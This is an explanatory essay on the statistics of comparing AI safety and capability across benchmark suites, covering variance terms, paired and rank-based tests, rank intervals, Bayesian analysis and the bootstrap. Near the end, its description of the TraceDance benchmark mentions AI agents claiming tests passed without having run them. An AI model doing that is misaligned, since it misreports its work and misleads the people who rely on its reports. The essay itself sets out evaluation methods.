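# Comparing the safety and capability of AI systems when the benchmark suite is itself a sample

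## What a comparison over a suite of benchmarks claims

An AI benchmark is a set of test items, each a question, prompt or task, with a rule for scoring a system's responses. Developers use benchmarks to find out how well a system reasons or writes code, and how it behaves when a user asks for help with a crime. No single benchmark covers something as broad as safety, so evaluators usually run several, called a suite, and compare systems over the whole suite. HELM Safety, for instance, averages five benchmarks into one number, and people commonly read that number as a measurement of a model's safety, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026).

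Somebody picked those five benchmarks, and another team could have picked five others on equally good grounds. Two models might then have changed places. So anyone who says that A is safer than B has to say over which benchmarks. In statistics, a population is the wider set that a claim is about. Here it is the set of benchmarks, real and possible, over which the comparison is meant to hold. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, explains why the population matters: hardly anyone wants to know about the particular items, and people report a score because they expect it to generalize.

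### Where chance and choice enter

A language model may give two different responses to the same prompt, because such models usually pick their words partly at random. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the score on an item into the model's average on that item and a random remainder. Averaging K runs per item divides the variance of the remainder by K. Many evaluators run each item only once. *SQBench* (Sun, 2026) ran 27 model configurations once on each of 220 workplace tasks, so it did not estimate how much the results would change on a second run.

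The items could have been different too. A benchmark of 1,000 harmful requests might have held another 1,000, so Miller treats the actual questions as a sample from an unseen "super-population". Items often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, and a group carries less information than the same number of items drawn separately. On the reading benchmark DROP, accounting for the groups tripled Miller's standard error, the typical size of an estimate's chance error. Grouping can also change which models appear to lead. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found 13 models in the leading tier of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, when it redrew single tasks at random, but only 4 when it redrew whole code repositories.

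A benchmark's results also depend on its scorer, which is the judge, rubric and threshold that turn a response into a score. On safety benchmarks, the judge is often another language model. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five such benchmarks and applied each one's scorer to responses to the prompts from all five. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marked 97% of the responses to its own prompts as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer marked about 12% of the same responses as unsafe. Evaluators select judges on purpose, so Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats judges as fixed and treats items and prompt wordings as random draws. The choice of judge still matters considerably. On 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, the panel of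 three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance.

The last source of variation is the choice of benchmarks. Systems rank differently on different benchmarks, and statisticians call the resulting part of the score variation the model-by-benchmark interaction. Differences in difficulty alone don't harm a comparison if all systems face the same benchmarks. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested leading models on four safety benchmarks, covering bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy, and estimated that this interaction made up about 58.8% of the random variance. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only five models.

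### Eight benchmarks, two standard errors

Suppose that systems A and B both take eight safety benchmarks of 1,000 items each. A's rate of safe responses minus B's rate is, benchmark by benchmark:

+0.10, +0.09, +0.07, +0.05, +0.03, 0, −0.02, −0.08

The mean is +0.03, so A looks safer by three percentage points. How much of that could be luck?

Both systems answered the same items, which allows a paired comparison. On each item the difference is +1 if only A responded safely, −1 if only B did, and 0 if they did equally well or badly. Let the standard deviation of these item differences be 0.5, about what one gets when the systems disagree on a quarter of the items. If the claim concerns these eight benchmarks and no others, the only thing left to chance is which items they happen to contain. Miller's paired formula divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of items:

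0.5 / √8,000 ≈ 0.0056

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the mean, from about 0.019 to 0.041, so it is well above zero. Intervals built this way contain the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions.

Now suppose instead that the claim is about safety benchmarks in general, and that the eight are a sample of them. The simplest assumption is i.i.d. sampling (independent and identically distributed), which means drawing each benchmark independently from the same population. The unit of the calculation is now the benchmark, and there are eight of those. The eight differences have a standard deviation of about 0.061, so the standard error of their mean is

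0.061 / √8 ≈ 0.0215

With so few values, the standard deviation is a rough estimate. The usual correction, which assumes that the differences are roughly normally distributed, replaces 1.96 with 2.365. The interval then runs from about −0.021 to 0.081, so A might be anywhere from two points less safe than B to eight points safer.

The scores are the same in both calculations. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) reports the same thing on real data from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. It compares 15 models using the single answer as the unit, then the subject, then the wording of the prompt. The mean difference between any two models was the same each time, and only its standard error and the number of units changed. The models separated cleanly when the units were single answers, but several overlapped when the units were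 subjects.

The same distinction applies within a single benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's accompanying announcement, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

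### Why more items do not help

One formula covers both standard errors. Write m for the number of benchmarks and n for the number of items in each. Let σ² be the variance of the item differences within a benchmark, and τ² the variance of the true A-minus-B difference from one benchmark to the next. Then

variance of the mean difference = τ²/m + σ²/(mn)

and the standard error is its square root. If the eight benchmarks are the whole target, no other benchmark could have taken their place, and the term with τ² drops out. What remains is 0.25/8,000, which gives 0.0056. If the eight are a sample, both terms count. In the example τ² comes to about 0.0035, so the benchmark term is about 0.00043 and the item term about 0.00003. Items contribute roughly 7% of the variance.

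The item term is the only one that contains n. Raising the number of items per benchmark from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the standard error only from 0.0215 to 0.0208, which is about as low as more items can bring it. The −0.08 on the last benchmark is already five standard errors below zero, counting item noise alone. More items would only establish more firmly that B is safer on that benchmark.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, prove the general version for leaderboards of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Their formula also divides the model-by-benchmark variance by the number of benchmarks alone, so this variance remains even as the number of tasks goes to infinity. A corollary suggests spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks. If the 8,000 items in the example were arranged as 80 benchmarks of 100 items, the standard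 error would be about 0.0086, and a mean of 0.03 would be clearly distinguishable from zero. This assumes that 80 benchmarks can be found in the same population, each as informative as one of the original eight, and that setting them up costs nothing. In Hardy and colleagues' own data, moving from one benchmark to nine with the same total number of tasks raised the projected reliability of model rankings from 0.44 to 0.75, where 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from lasting differences between the models.

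The same arithmetic applies to judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that the error from judges' disagreement about which system is better shrinks with the number of judges, not the number of items. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, under its own protocol, two judges with 30 items reached a reliability of 0.75, which one judge needed 77 items to reach. One judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of items. This limit applies when judges grade responses one at a time, and it almost vanished when they picked the better of two responses. If the error from judge disagreement is large and the evaluator leaves it out, adding items narrows the confidence interval without reducing that error. In Messing's data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, such intervals contained the right value less often as the number of items grew.

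### The vocabulary of testing

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the tester hopes to reject. In the example, this could be that A is no safer than B on average over the population. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. This null hypothesis allows a range of differences, so the tester calculates the p-value using the one that makes rejection hardest, a difference of exactly zero. The level of the test, by convention often 0.05, is the highest risk the tester will accept of rejecting a true null hypothesis. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below this level.

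The p-value for A's lead is about 0.00000004 if the eight benchmarks are the whole target, but about 0.10 if they are a sample, in which case a test at level 0.05 does not reject the null hypothesis. The p-value is calculated by assuming the null hypothesis, so 0.10 does not mean a 10% probability that A is no safer than B, though it is commonly misread that way. The failure to reject is also not evidence that the two systems are equally safe, because the interval from −0.021 to 0.081 includes a large advantage.

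Permutation tests require exchangeability, a weaker condition than i.i.d. sampling. Observations are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint probabilities unchanged. I.i.d. draws always have this property, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. For example, eight benchmarks picked at random from a pool of twenty are exchangeable but not independent, since each pick removes a candidate from the pool. Exchangeability justifies shuffling labels. If systems A and B are alike in every respect that matters, swapping their names on a benchmark leaves the probabilities unchanged, and many such swaps show how large a difference chance alone can produce.

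Neither condition holds automatically. In *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024) observe that evaluators often know little about how a data set got into a suite, and that the field has no method for randomly sampling from all possible problems. They still advise against treating a suite as a complete survey.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

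A's average score is 0.03 higher than B's, but A scores lower than B on two of the eight benchmarks. Dominance is a stricter standard than a higher average. On a single measure, A dominates B over a suite if A scores at least as high as B on every benchmark and higher on at least one. A does not meet that standard here.

Safety evaluations seldom use only one measure. A system that refuses every request never says anything harmful but is useless, so evaluators may also record how often it helps with harmless requests. With several measures, one system beats another on a benchmark if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the systems that no single rival beats on every benchmark. In the table below, the differences in safety between A and B are the same as on two of the eight benchmarks, and the other figures are invented.

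| System | Benchmark 1: safe | Benchmark 1: helpful | Benchmark 8: safe | Benchmark 8: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

B beats C on both benchmarks, so C is off the front. Neither A nor B beats the other on either benchmark, because the safer system is less helpful each time, so both stay on the front. C's exclusion is fragile, because if C had scored 0.86 for helpfulness on benchmark 1, B would no longer beat it there, and C would join the front despite trailing B on every other score.

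Adding benchmarks to a suite can therefore enlarge the Pareto front but never shrink it, because each new benchmark gives a weak system another chance to avoid being dominated. Jansen and colleagues compared seven machine-learning methods on 80 data sets by accuracy and computing time, and all seven were on the front. A front that includes every method can't wrongly exclude one, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them. Jansen and colleagues instead propose generalized stochastic dominance, which compares expected utilities and so also accounts for how often results occur and how large the differences are.

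### Two meanings of contamination

People who build AI systems mostly use "contamination" to mean that test items have leaked into a model's training data, so that the model's score overstates its ability. The obvious defence is to keep the test items secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported in July 2026 that NIST had set up a programme to test models on data sets their developers cannot see.

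In robust statistics, "contamination" has an older, separate meaning. A sample is contaminated if some of its units come from an arbitrary other distribution and nobody knows which ones. In Jansen and colleagues' version, up to k of the s data sets in a suite may come from another distribution, which makes the degree of contamination k/s. One stray benchmark among the eight would be a contamination of 12.5%. Hiding the test data does not prevent this, since a benchmark that no developer has seen can still be unrepresentative of the population. Statistical contamination may result from a leak, for example if A trained on the items of one benchmark and B did not, but it may also result from an odd choice of topic or a broken scorer.

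### Four views of the suite

Whether A's lead of 0.03 comes with the narrow interval, the wide one or neither depends on how one interprets the eight benchmarks. If they are the whole target of the comparison, a claim about A and B applies only to them. If they are a random sample, the claim is about the population and has to allow for the other benchmarks that might have been drawn. A more cautious interpretation is that they are a sample, but an unknown part of it is unrepresentative. One then looks for conclusions that hold in the worst case over a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions used when no single one can be justified. A fourth interpretation, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results support, is that the benchmarks are instruments that measure different things, in which case their average may not measure anything in particular.

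## The view that the suite itself is the target

The narrow interval for A's lead, from 0.019 to 0.041, applies only to the eight named benchmarks. There is a serious case for limiting the claim to them, though this may seem to avoid the question. The case starts from how people put suites together.

Teams usually build a benchmark suite from a list of things they want to cover, not by drawing tasks at random. SQBench's 220 workplace tasks consist of 100 basic ones, 60 that combine several skills, and 60 divided equally among finance, industry, healthcare and public administration. Sun calls them abstractions of work patterns "rather than a statistically representative sample" of occupations or deployments, and limits the results to this task set. Such a suite should be judged on whether it leaves out anything important. Testing specialists call this content validity. According to Stanford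 AIMS Lab, it rests on experts comparing the items with a definition of the subject, not on statistical analysis. A standard error calculated as if the 15 finance tasks were a random sample would not measure how well they cover finance.

If the suite is a sample, it should be possible to say what population it comes from. That could be all the safety benchmarks published so far, or all those that a competent team might write. Social scientists have long argued about the same problem with convenience samples. *Caveats for using statistical significance tests in research assessments* (2011) follows the statisticians Berk and Freedman, who objected that researchers define the "super-population" circularly, as whatever the data would have come from if they were a random sample. In their view, "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". Student, the inventor of the t-test, had taken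 the opposite view in 1908, writing that the indefinitely large population behind a sample "need not actually exist" (quoted in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, 2025). A hypothetical population is fine as mathematics, but it is only useful if it has some known relation to how the data arose, and for most suites that relation rests on somebody's judgment.

A claim about named tests avoids the problem. Anyone who has the items, the scorer and access to both systems can run the tests and see which system scores higher. SQBench doesn't fully allow this, because Sun keeps the official tasks hidden to prevent leaks. Outsiders can check the published totals but not the scoring behind them.

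### Finite and superpopulation targets

Statisticians distinguish two things that one might try to estimate. A finite-population target is an average over a list of units that exist. A superpopulation target is an average over the process that supposedly produced the list. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) splits the error of an estimate along this line. For a suite of benchmarks the split is

estimate − population value = (estimate − suite value) + (suite value − population value)

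where the suite value is the A-minus-B difference on the whole suite with all chance error removed. The second bracket gives rise to the τ² term in the variance formula, which drops out once the suite is the target.

The first bracket can disappear. If an evaluator runs a random n of the suite's N items, the usual variance formula must be multiplied by 1 − n/N, the finite-population correction described in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026). Running half the items therefore gives half the variance of the usual formula. When n equals N, no randomness is left, as *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) notes. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains that a medical trial can include every member of a population and still leave uncertainty, because each person reveals only one outcome, with the treatment or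 without it. An evaluator can avoid this problem by giving the same item to both A and B.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study how to compare language models from usage logs when users chose their own model. They want to know how well each model would do on average over all the outputs it might produce. For one test, they instead stored one summary of each of 48 news articles from each of 20 models, and measured six estimation methods against this "finite cached target". The target does not include any further summaries a model might write of the same article, so the only randomness comes from the users and ratings from which the methods learn. Jin and Syrgkanis state that the stored summaries only approximate the wider quantity, and that a live randomized evaluation should confirm any decision about deployment.

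Results for the same method can also differ between the two targets. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) reports results for a fixed pool of items and for freshly drawn pools, as answers to distinct questions. The proposed method had an advantage in both cases, but a smaller one when the pool varied.

A finite target has to include the weights as well as the tests, even when the choice of weights doesn't change the ranking. SQBench's main score gives 60% of the weight to tasks that combine several skills and 20% to each of the other groups. On that score, DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its high reasoning setting scores higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash, 47.1% to 40.5%. If all 220 tasks count equally, it scores lower, 37.3% to 39.5%. Kimi K3 comes first under all five weightings that Sun tried, so the choice matters mostly in the middle of the ranking. It may not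 affect the ranking at all. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) applied three weightings, fixed in advance, to 15 models' MMLU results, and the scores changed but the ranking didn't.

### The uncertainty that remains

Even the narrow interval for A's lead is too wide if the claim concerns exactly those 8,000 items, because it was calculated as if the items could vary. NIST likewise notes that the common formula, which divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items, overstates the uncertainty about performance on the fixed questions.

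With the items fixed, only the variation in a system's responses to the same item is left. Suppose that A responds safely to item i with probability aᵢ and B with probability bᵢ, and that each system takes all n items K times. If the responses are independent, then

variance of the mean difference = Σ [aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) + bᵢ(1 − bᵢ)] / (K n²)

Under this view, an item adds nothing to the standard error of the difference between two systems' scores if neither system's result changes from run to run. Suppose 900 items in a 1,000-item benchmark are like this, and each system has a 50% chance of responding safely on each of the other 100. The standard error is 0.0071 after one run and 0.0022 after ten. Repeated runs are therefore very useful, and without them Sun declines to infer stable differences from small gaps in the ranking.

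Judges can also be treated as fixed, which makes the results look more reliable. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data in which three language models grade 120 pieces of writing using four wordings of the same instructions. If each combination is run once and the twelve grades for each piece are averaged, the variance due to lasting differences between the pieces is 1.089. The three models' disagreement about which pieces are better adds 0.051, and other errors that affect the order add 0.028. If the disagreement counts as error, the reliability of the averages is 1.089/1.168, or 0.93. But if these three models are the only graders of interest, their joint opinion is what is being measured, so the 0.051 is added to the numerator and reliability rises to 0.98 for the same grades. Kishore regards the higher figure as legitimate "only for the narrower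 claim" and asks researchers to state which claim they are making. Fixing a suite likewise turns the model-by-benchmark interaction from error into part of A's lead.

### Rank intervals

When there are more than two systems, readers usually want a ranking. A rank confidence interval gives the range of positions that the data allow for each system. Neuhof and Benjamini build theirs from pairwise tests. For every ordered pair of models, they test the null hypothesis that the first is no better than the second, using a paired t-test on the differences in score. Then they count. With 1 as the top position,

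best possible rank = 1 + number of rivals significantly better

worst possible rank = number of models − number of rivals significantly worse

If one of a model's four rivals is significantly better, two are significantly worse and one is not significantly different, the model's rank interval is 2 to 3.

Running this many tests would produce false positives, so Neuhof and Benjamini apply Holm's correction. It orders the p-values and compares the smallest with the level divided by the number of tests, the next with the level divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. For a single model among 15, there are 14 tests in each direction. At 95% confidence, each direction gets a level of 0.025, so the smallest p-value must be below about 0.0018. The resulting intervals have marginal coverage, meaning each has at least a 95% chance of containing that model's true rank. This guarantee doesn't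 extend to a model that a reader picks out because it came first. For that, the intervals need simultaneous coverage, a 95% chance that all of them are right at once. The correction then treats all 210 comparisons as one family, which lowers the threshold for the smallest p-value to about 0.00024 and widens the intervals.

On MMLU, with single answers as the units, every model's interval contained just one rank. Neuhof and Benjamini say that this analysis supports conclusions only about the specific evaluation set. Strictly, the t-test doesn't fit that target either, because its standard error comes from the spread across answers, which assumes that other answers could have been drawn. If the target is the recorded answers themselves, no test is needed, and the model with the higher average is ahead. Its lead may still be too small to matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini required a difference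 of more than two percentage points, the intervals overlapped even with single answers as the units.

They studied one benchmark and left combining several to future work. Extending the method to a fixed suite with comparable scores is fairly easy. The evaluator averages the differences over the m benchmarks, sums their squared standard errors, divides that sum by m², and then tests and counts as before. This assumes that errors on different benchmarks are independent and that the benchmarks are well chosen.

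### Choosing 23 benchmarks out of 44

InfiX AI documented such a choice in *InfiX-V1* (2026), its report on a new language model. The team started with 44 candidate units and counted how many of 24 other models' reports included each one. It then measured how much scores fluctuated near the end of training, how consistently two halves of a benchmark ranked the models, how many pairs of models a benchmark could separate, and how closely its ranking matched those of others in the same domain. The team kept the most widely reported benchmarks, removed near-duplicates, and dropped those that were both rarely reported and of low quality, which left 23. Four of these, including GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, fell below the team's quality floor, but it kept them so that readers could compare results with other reports.

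The team then compared its suite with one chosen by popularity alone and with 5,000 suites drawn at random from the same pool, each with the same number of benchmarks per domain.

| Criterion | Chosen suite | Random suites: mean (5th to 95th percentile) | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of reports using a benchmark | 11.0 | 9.1 (7.7 to 10.5) | 12.7 |
| Model pairs separated | 74.6% | 71.8% (67.7 to 75.8) | 71.9% |
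| Split-half reliability | 0.883 | 0.866 (0.842 to 0.891) | 0.867 |
| Redundancy (lower is better) | 0.349 | 0.376 (0.337 to 0.417) | 0.409 |
| Rank agreement with the full pool | 0.769 | 0.782 (0.615 to 0.923) | 0.667 |

The chosen suite is a slightly better instrument than the average random one. On each of separation, reliability and redundancy, more than 5% of random suites did at least as well. The results show more clearly that popularity is a poor guide, since the most popular benchmarks include many near-duplicates and agree least with the pool. Careful selection did not make the suite more representative of the 44 candidates than the average random draw. That isn't a failure if the aim was a clean, comparable set of tests, but good measurement properties are not evidence of representativeness.

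InfiX AI could also have taken a middle course and made the whole pool of 44 listed benchmark units its target. If 23 units were drawn at random from that pool, the finite-population correction would multiply the variance by 1 − 23/44, cutting the standard error by about 31%. The correction doesn't apply to InfiX AI's suite because InfiX AI chose the units deliberately.

### What "A is safer" leaves out

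The claim "A is safer" does not mention benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that when people use a score to certify a system as safe, they read it as a statement about a hidden property of the system. Decisions also concern the future, since a company that installs A will expose it to requests that no benchmark contains. *Sampling Issues in Bibliometric Analysis* (2014) reviews the same dispute over complete sets of publication data and collects reasons for treating them as samples: more data will follow next year, and the difference between complete and partial coverage is often "only a matter of degree" when the data are used as a basis for action.

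The natural reply is to narrow the claim to the suite itself. "On these eight benchmarks, equally weighted and with these scorers, A gave a larger share of safe responses than B" is true or false regardless of what other benchmarks exist. Similarly, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators define in advance what they are measuring and acknowledge what they exclude, so that the definition limits the claims they can make. The guidance was written mainly for tests of capability.

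The reply is logically sound, but in practice writers tend to drop the qualification, sometimes within a single document. The summary of *InfiX-V1* describes the base model as surpassing DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, without mentioning the suite. The base model's average over the 23 benchmarks is higher, 80.59 against 79.29, but the DeepSeek model scored higher on at least eight of them. Limiting the claim to the suite makes it accurate, but a reader who wants to know about other requests still needs an argument that the suite either covers the intended use or is a fair sample of something larger.

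Some decisions don't need that argument. A developer who wants to know whether an update has made a system worse on last month's tests can rerun the same items with the same scorer. A buyer can write a minimum score on a named suite into a contract, and both sides can check it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents benchmark results as useful for procurement, while warning that they cannot serve every purpose. A publisher choosing among 20 stored summaries for each of 48 articles is in an even better position, because it only needs to evaluate those summaries.

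Narrow results can also be enough to stop a release. If A gives usable instructions for a serious crime in response to one item, the developer can withhold A without knowing anything about a population of benchmarks. Safe answers to the same items would not justify releasing A, because a user may ask for something the suite did not include.

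## The view that the suite is a random sample

Machine-learning researchers have a standard way of generalizing beyond a suite, which goes back to Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006). Classifiers are programs that sort cases into categories, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail. Before it, researchers would test a new classifier on a dozen public data sets but had no agreed way to tell whether it was better overall.

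Demšar counts each data set as one observation, so the sample size is the number of data sets, however many cases each contains. He requires the scores within a data set to be reliable but does not use their variance. Leaving it out loses nothing, because the spread of the observed differences across data sets already contains both the τ² term and the item noise.

Some researchers counted only the data sets on which one method won significantly, and Demšar objects to this. Suppose method A beats method B on all of 1,000 independent data sets, but never by a significant margin. The count would be zero, even though luck could explain any one of the wins but not all 1,000.

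### The Wilcoxon test on eight benchmarks

The wide interval for A's lead came from a t-test calculation, which Demšar considers unsafe for small collections of data sets. The test assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which is hard to check with so few data sets. It also treats a five-point difference as equivalent on every data set. Outliers can distort the result too. If A's lead on the first benchmark were 0.40 instead of 0.10, its mean lead would more than double, but the t statistic would fall from 1.39 to 1.32 because the standard error would grow by a larger factor.

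Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead. The evaluator ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and then adds up the ranks for each system. Demšar splits the ranks of zero differences evenly between the systems and ignores one zero if there is an odd number of them, so the single zero in the example drops out, leaving seven differences.

| Difference | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
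|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by size | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The negative differences have ranks 1 and 5, which add up to 6, and the positive ranks add up to 22. Under the null hypothesis, the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero, so all 2⁷ = 128 patterns of signs are equally probable. In 14 of them, the negative ranks add up to 6 or less. That gives a one-sided p-value of 14/128, or about 0.11, and a two-sided p-value of about 0.22. The two-sided test would be significant at the 0.05 level only if the smaller sum were 2 or less.

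Treating the suite as the whole target gave a p-value of about 0.00000004. The t-test over benchmarks and the Wilcoxon test both give two-sided p-values of about 0.21, so the choice of unit matters far more here than the choice of test.

Ranks limit the influence of outliers, but in a safety comparison an outlier may matter most. Suppose B's lead on the last benchmark were 0.60 instead of 0.08. A would be 3.5 points less safe on average, but the rank sums would still favour A, 20 to 8. Demšar prefers methods that behave well on as many problems as possible, which is reasonable for classifiers. Someone worried about rare, severe failures may also want to see the mean or the result on the worst benchmark.

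The sign test counts wins and ignores the size of the differences. A's five wins against two losses give a two-sided p-value of 0.45. This test needs the fewest assumptions but has the least power. Demšar also drew ten data sets at random from a collection of forty, 1,000 times, biasing the draws by varying amounts to favor one method. The Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis more often than the t-test in almost all cases, and the sign test was much weaker than either.

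A suite can be too small for any difference between systems to reach significance. With five benchmarks, the number in HELM Safety, the lowest two-sided p-value that the Wilcoxon or sign test can give is 2/32, or 0.0625. Even a win on all five would not be significant at the 0.05 level.

### Several systems and many comparisons

For more than two systems, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. The evaluator ranks the k systems on each of N benchmarks and averages each system's ranks. If the systems are equally good, the averages should all be close to (k + 1)/2. With Rⱼ for the average rank of system j, the statistic is

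χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [ΣRⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4]

Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 data sets. The basic version has an average rank of 3.14, where 1 is best. Tuning one setting gives 2.00, tuning another gives 2.89, and tuning both gives 1.96. The statistic is 9.28, enough to reject the hypothesis that all four are equally good.

The Friedman test doesn't identify which versions differ, so the researcher needs a follow-up test. The Nemenyi test compares every pair, and in this example two versions differ significantly only if their average ranks are at least 1.25 apart. The largest gap is 1.18, so no pair differs significantly. But if the researcher had planned to compare only the three tuned versions with the basic one, there would be three comparisons instead of six. With Holm's correction, two of the tuned versions are then significantly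 better, with p-values of 0.016 and 0.019 against thresholds of 0.017 and 0.025. Because the choice of comparisons can change the result, a researcher has to make it before seeing the data.

Another weakness of average ranks is that whether A and B differ significantly can depend on which other systems are compared with them, as Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) show in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* In one of their examples, A scores 50 on ten data sets and 80 on ten others, while B does the reverse. The two are level when compared alone. Adding three more systems makes their average ranks differ by 1.5, which is significant, although their scores have not changed. The paper also compares one pair of real classifiers on 54 data sets in ten different pools of four, and the difference was significant in seven of the pools. A developer could benefit from this,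 even unintentionally, by entering several weaker versions of its own system. Benavoli and colleagues recommend running the Wilcoxon or sign test on each pair and correcting for the number of pairs.

The correction can sharply reduce the power to detect differences. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so the simple Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, requires a p-value below about 0.0014, as does the first step of Holm's. With eight benchmarks, the lowest possible two-sided p-value from a Wilcoxon test is 0.0078, so no pair could pass. It would take at least eleven benchmarks for a pair to pass, even if one system beat the other on every benchmark. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) extended Demšar's approach with more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs of systems.

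Leaving out the correction for multiple comparisons can make a result look significant when it isn't. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected developers' scores on 148 benchmarks and tested whether a ranking based on the full collection predicts results on unseen benchmarks better than one based on ten selected benchmarks. In their broader test, the full collection predicted better, with a rank correlation higher by 0.036. When they removed 38 benchmarks with conflicting evaluation settings, the gain fell to 0.024 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.050). That gain would count as significant on its own, but it was one of twenty comparisons, and its p-value after Holm's correction was 0.61.

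### Probabilities instead of p-values

Ten years after his first paper, Demšar joined Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) in calling for researchers to abandon such tests. *Time for a Change* argues that researchers want to know the probability that one method is better, which a p-value does not give. It adds that no two methods are exactly equal, so enough data will always reject the null hypothesis, however small the difference.

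Benavoli and colleagues propose a Bayesian alternative. The analyst starts from a prior distribution over possible values of the difference and updates it on the data to get a posterior distribution. The analyst also sets a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. For classifiers, they suggest one percentage point either way.

Their simplest model can be applied to the running example by treating the eight differences as independent draws from a normal distribution, with a prior that favours no particular value. The posterior for the mean difference is then centred on 0.03, and the probabilities are roughly these:

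- 0.81 that A is safer by more than one point
- 0.14 that the two are practically equivalent
- 0.05 that B is safer by more than one point

None of the three probabilities reaches 0.95, the threshold that Benavoli and colleagues use for automatic decisions, so the comparison is undecided. Still, a buyer who has to choose between A and B learns more from them than from "not significant". The probability that A is no safer at all is 0.10, the same as the one-sided p-value from the t-test. The two match because of the particular prior used here, and only someone who accepts that prior and the model can read 0.10 as a probability.

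The approach can also find evidence that two methods are equivalent. Benavoli and colleagues compared two classifiers on each of 54 data sets separately. A conventional test found no significant difference on 35 of them. On six of those 35, the Bayesian analysis put the probability of practical equivalence above 0.95. They also offer Bayesian versions of the signed-rank test and of a hierarchical t-test for comparisons across a collection of data sets.

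They count it as an advantage that the posterior doesn't depend on the researcher's sampling intentions, such as a plan to stop after a certain number of data sets. The posterior still depends on the assumption that the benchmarks are a random sample, so if the eight benchmarks are unlike the rest of the population, it is off by as much as the t-test is.

### Resampling 107 benchmarks

The bootstrap does not assume a particular shape for the distribution. The evaluator draws benchmarks from the suite at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the suite, so some benchmarks appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator then recalculates every system's score and rank, and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The spread of the results is an estimate of the spread across new suites from the same population.

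*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on an unusually large suite of 107 benchmarks, weighted equally, and resampled the benchmarks 5,000 times. Its system builds the benchmarks from recordings of AI agents at work. Each benchmark covers one undesirable behaviour, such as claiming that tests passed without having run them, and a few cover two. The model being tested receives a recording up to the moment before the original agent went wrong and writes the next turn, which a panel of three language models grades.

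| Model | Pass rate | 95% interval | 95% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.5% | 28.7 to 38.2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.3% | 24.8 to 34.0 | 2 to 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.6% | 24.2 to 33.2 | 2 to 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.5% | 24.3 to 32.8 | 2 to 5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.2% | 23.4 to 31.1 | 2 to 5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 23.5% | 19.5 to 27.7 | 6 to 9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 23.3% | 19.3 to 27.7 | 6 to 9 |
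| Kimi-K3 | 23.3% | 19.2 to 27.8 | 6 to 9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 22.9% | 19.1 to 26.9 | 6 to 9 |

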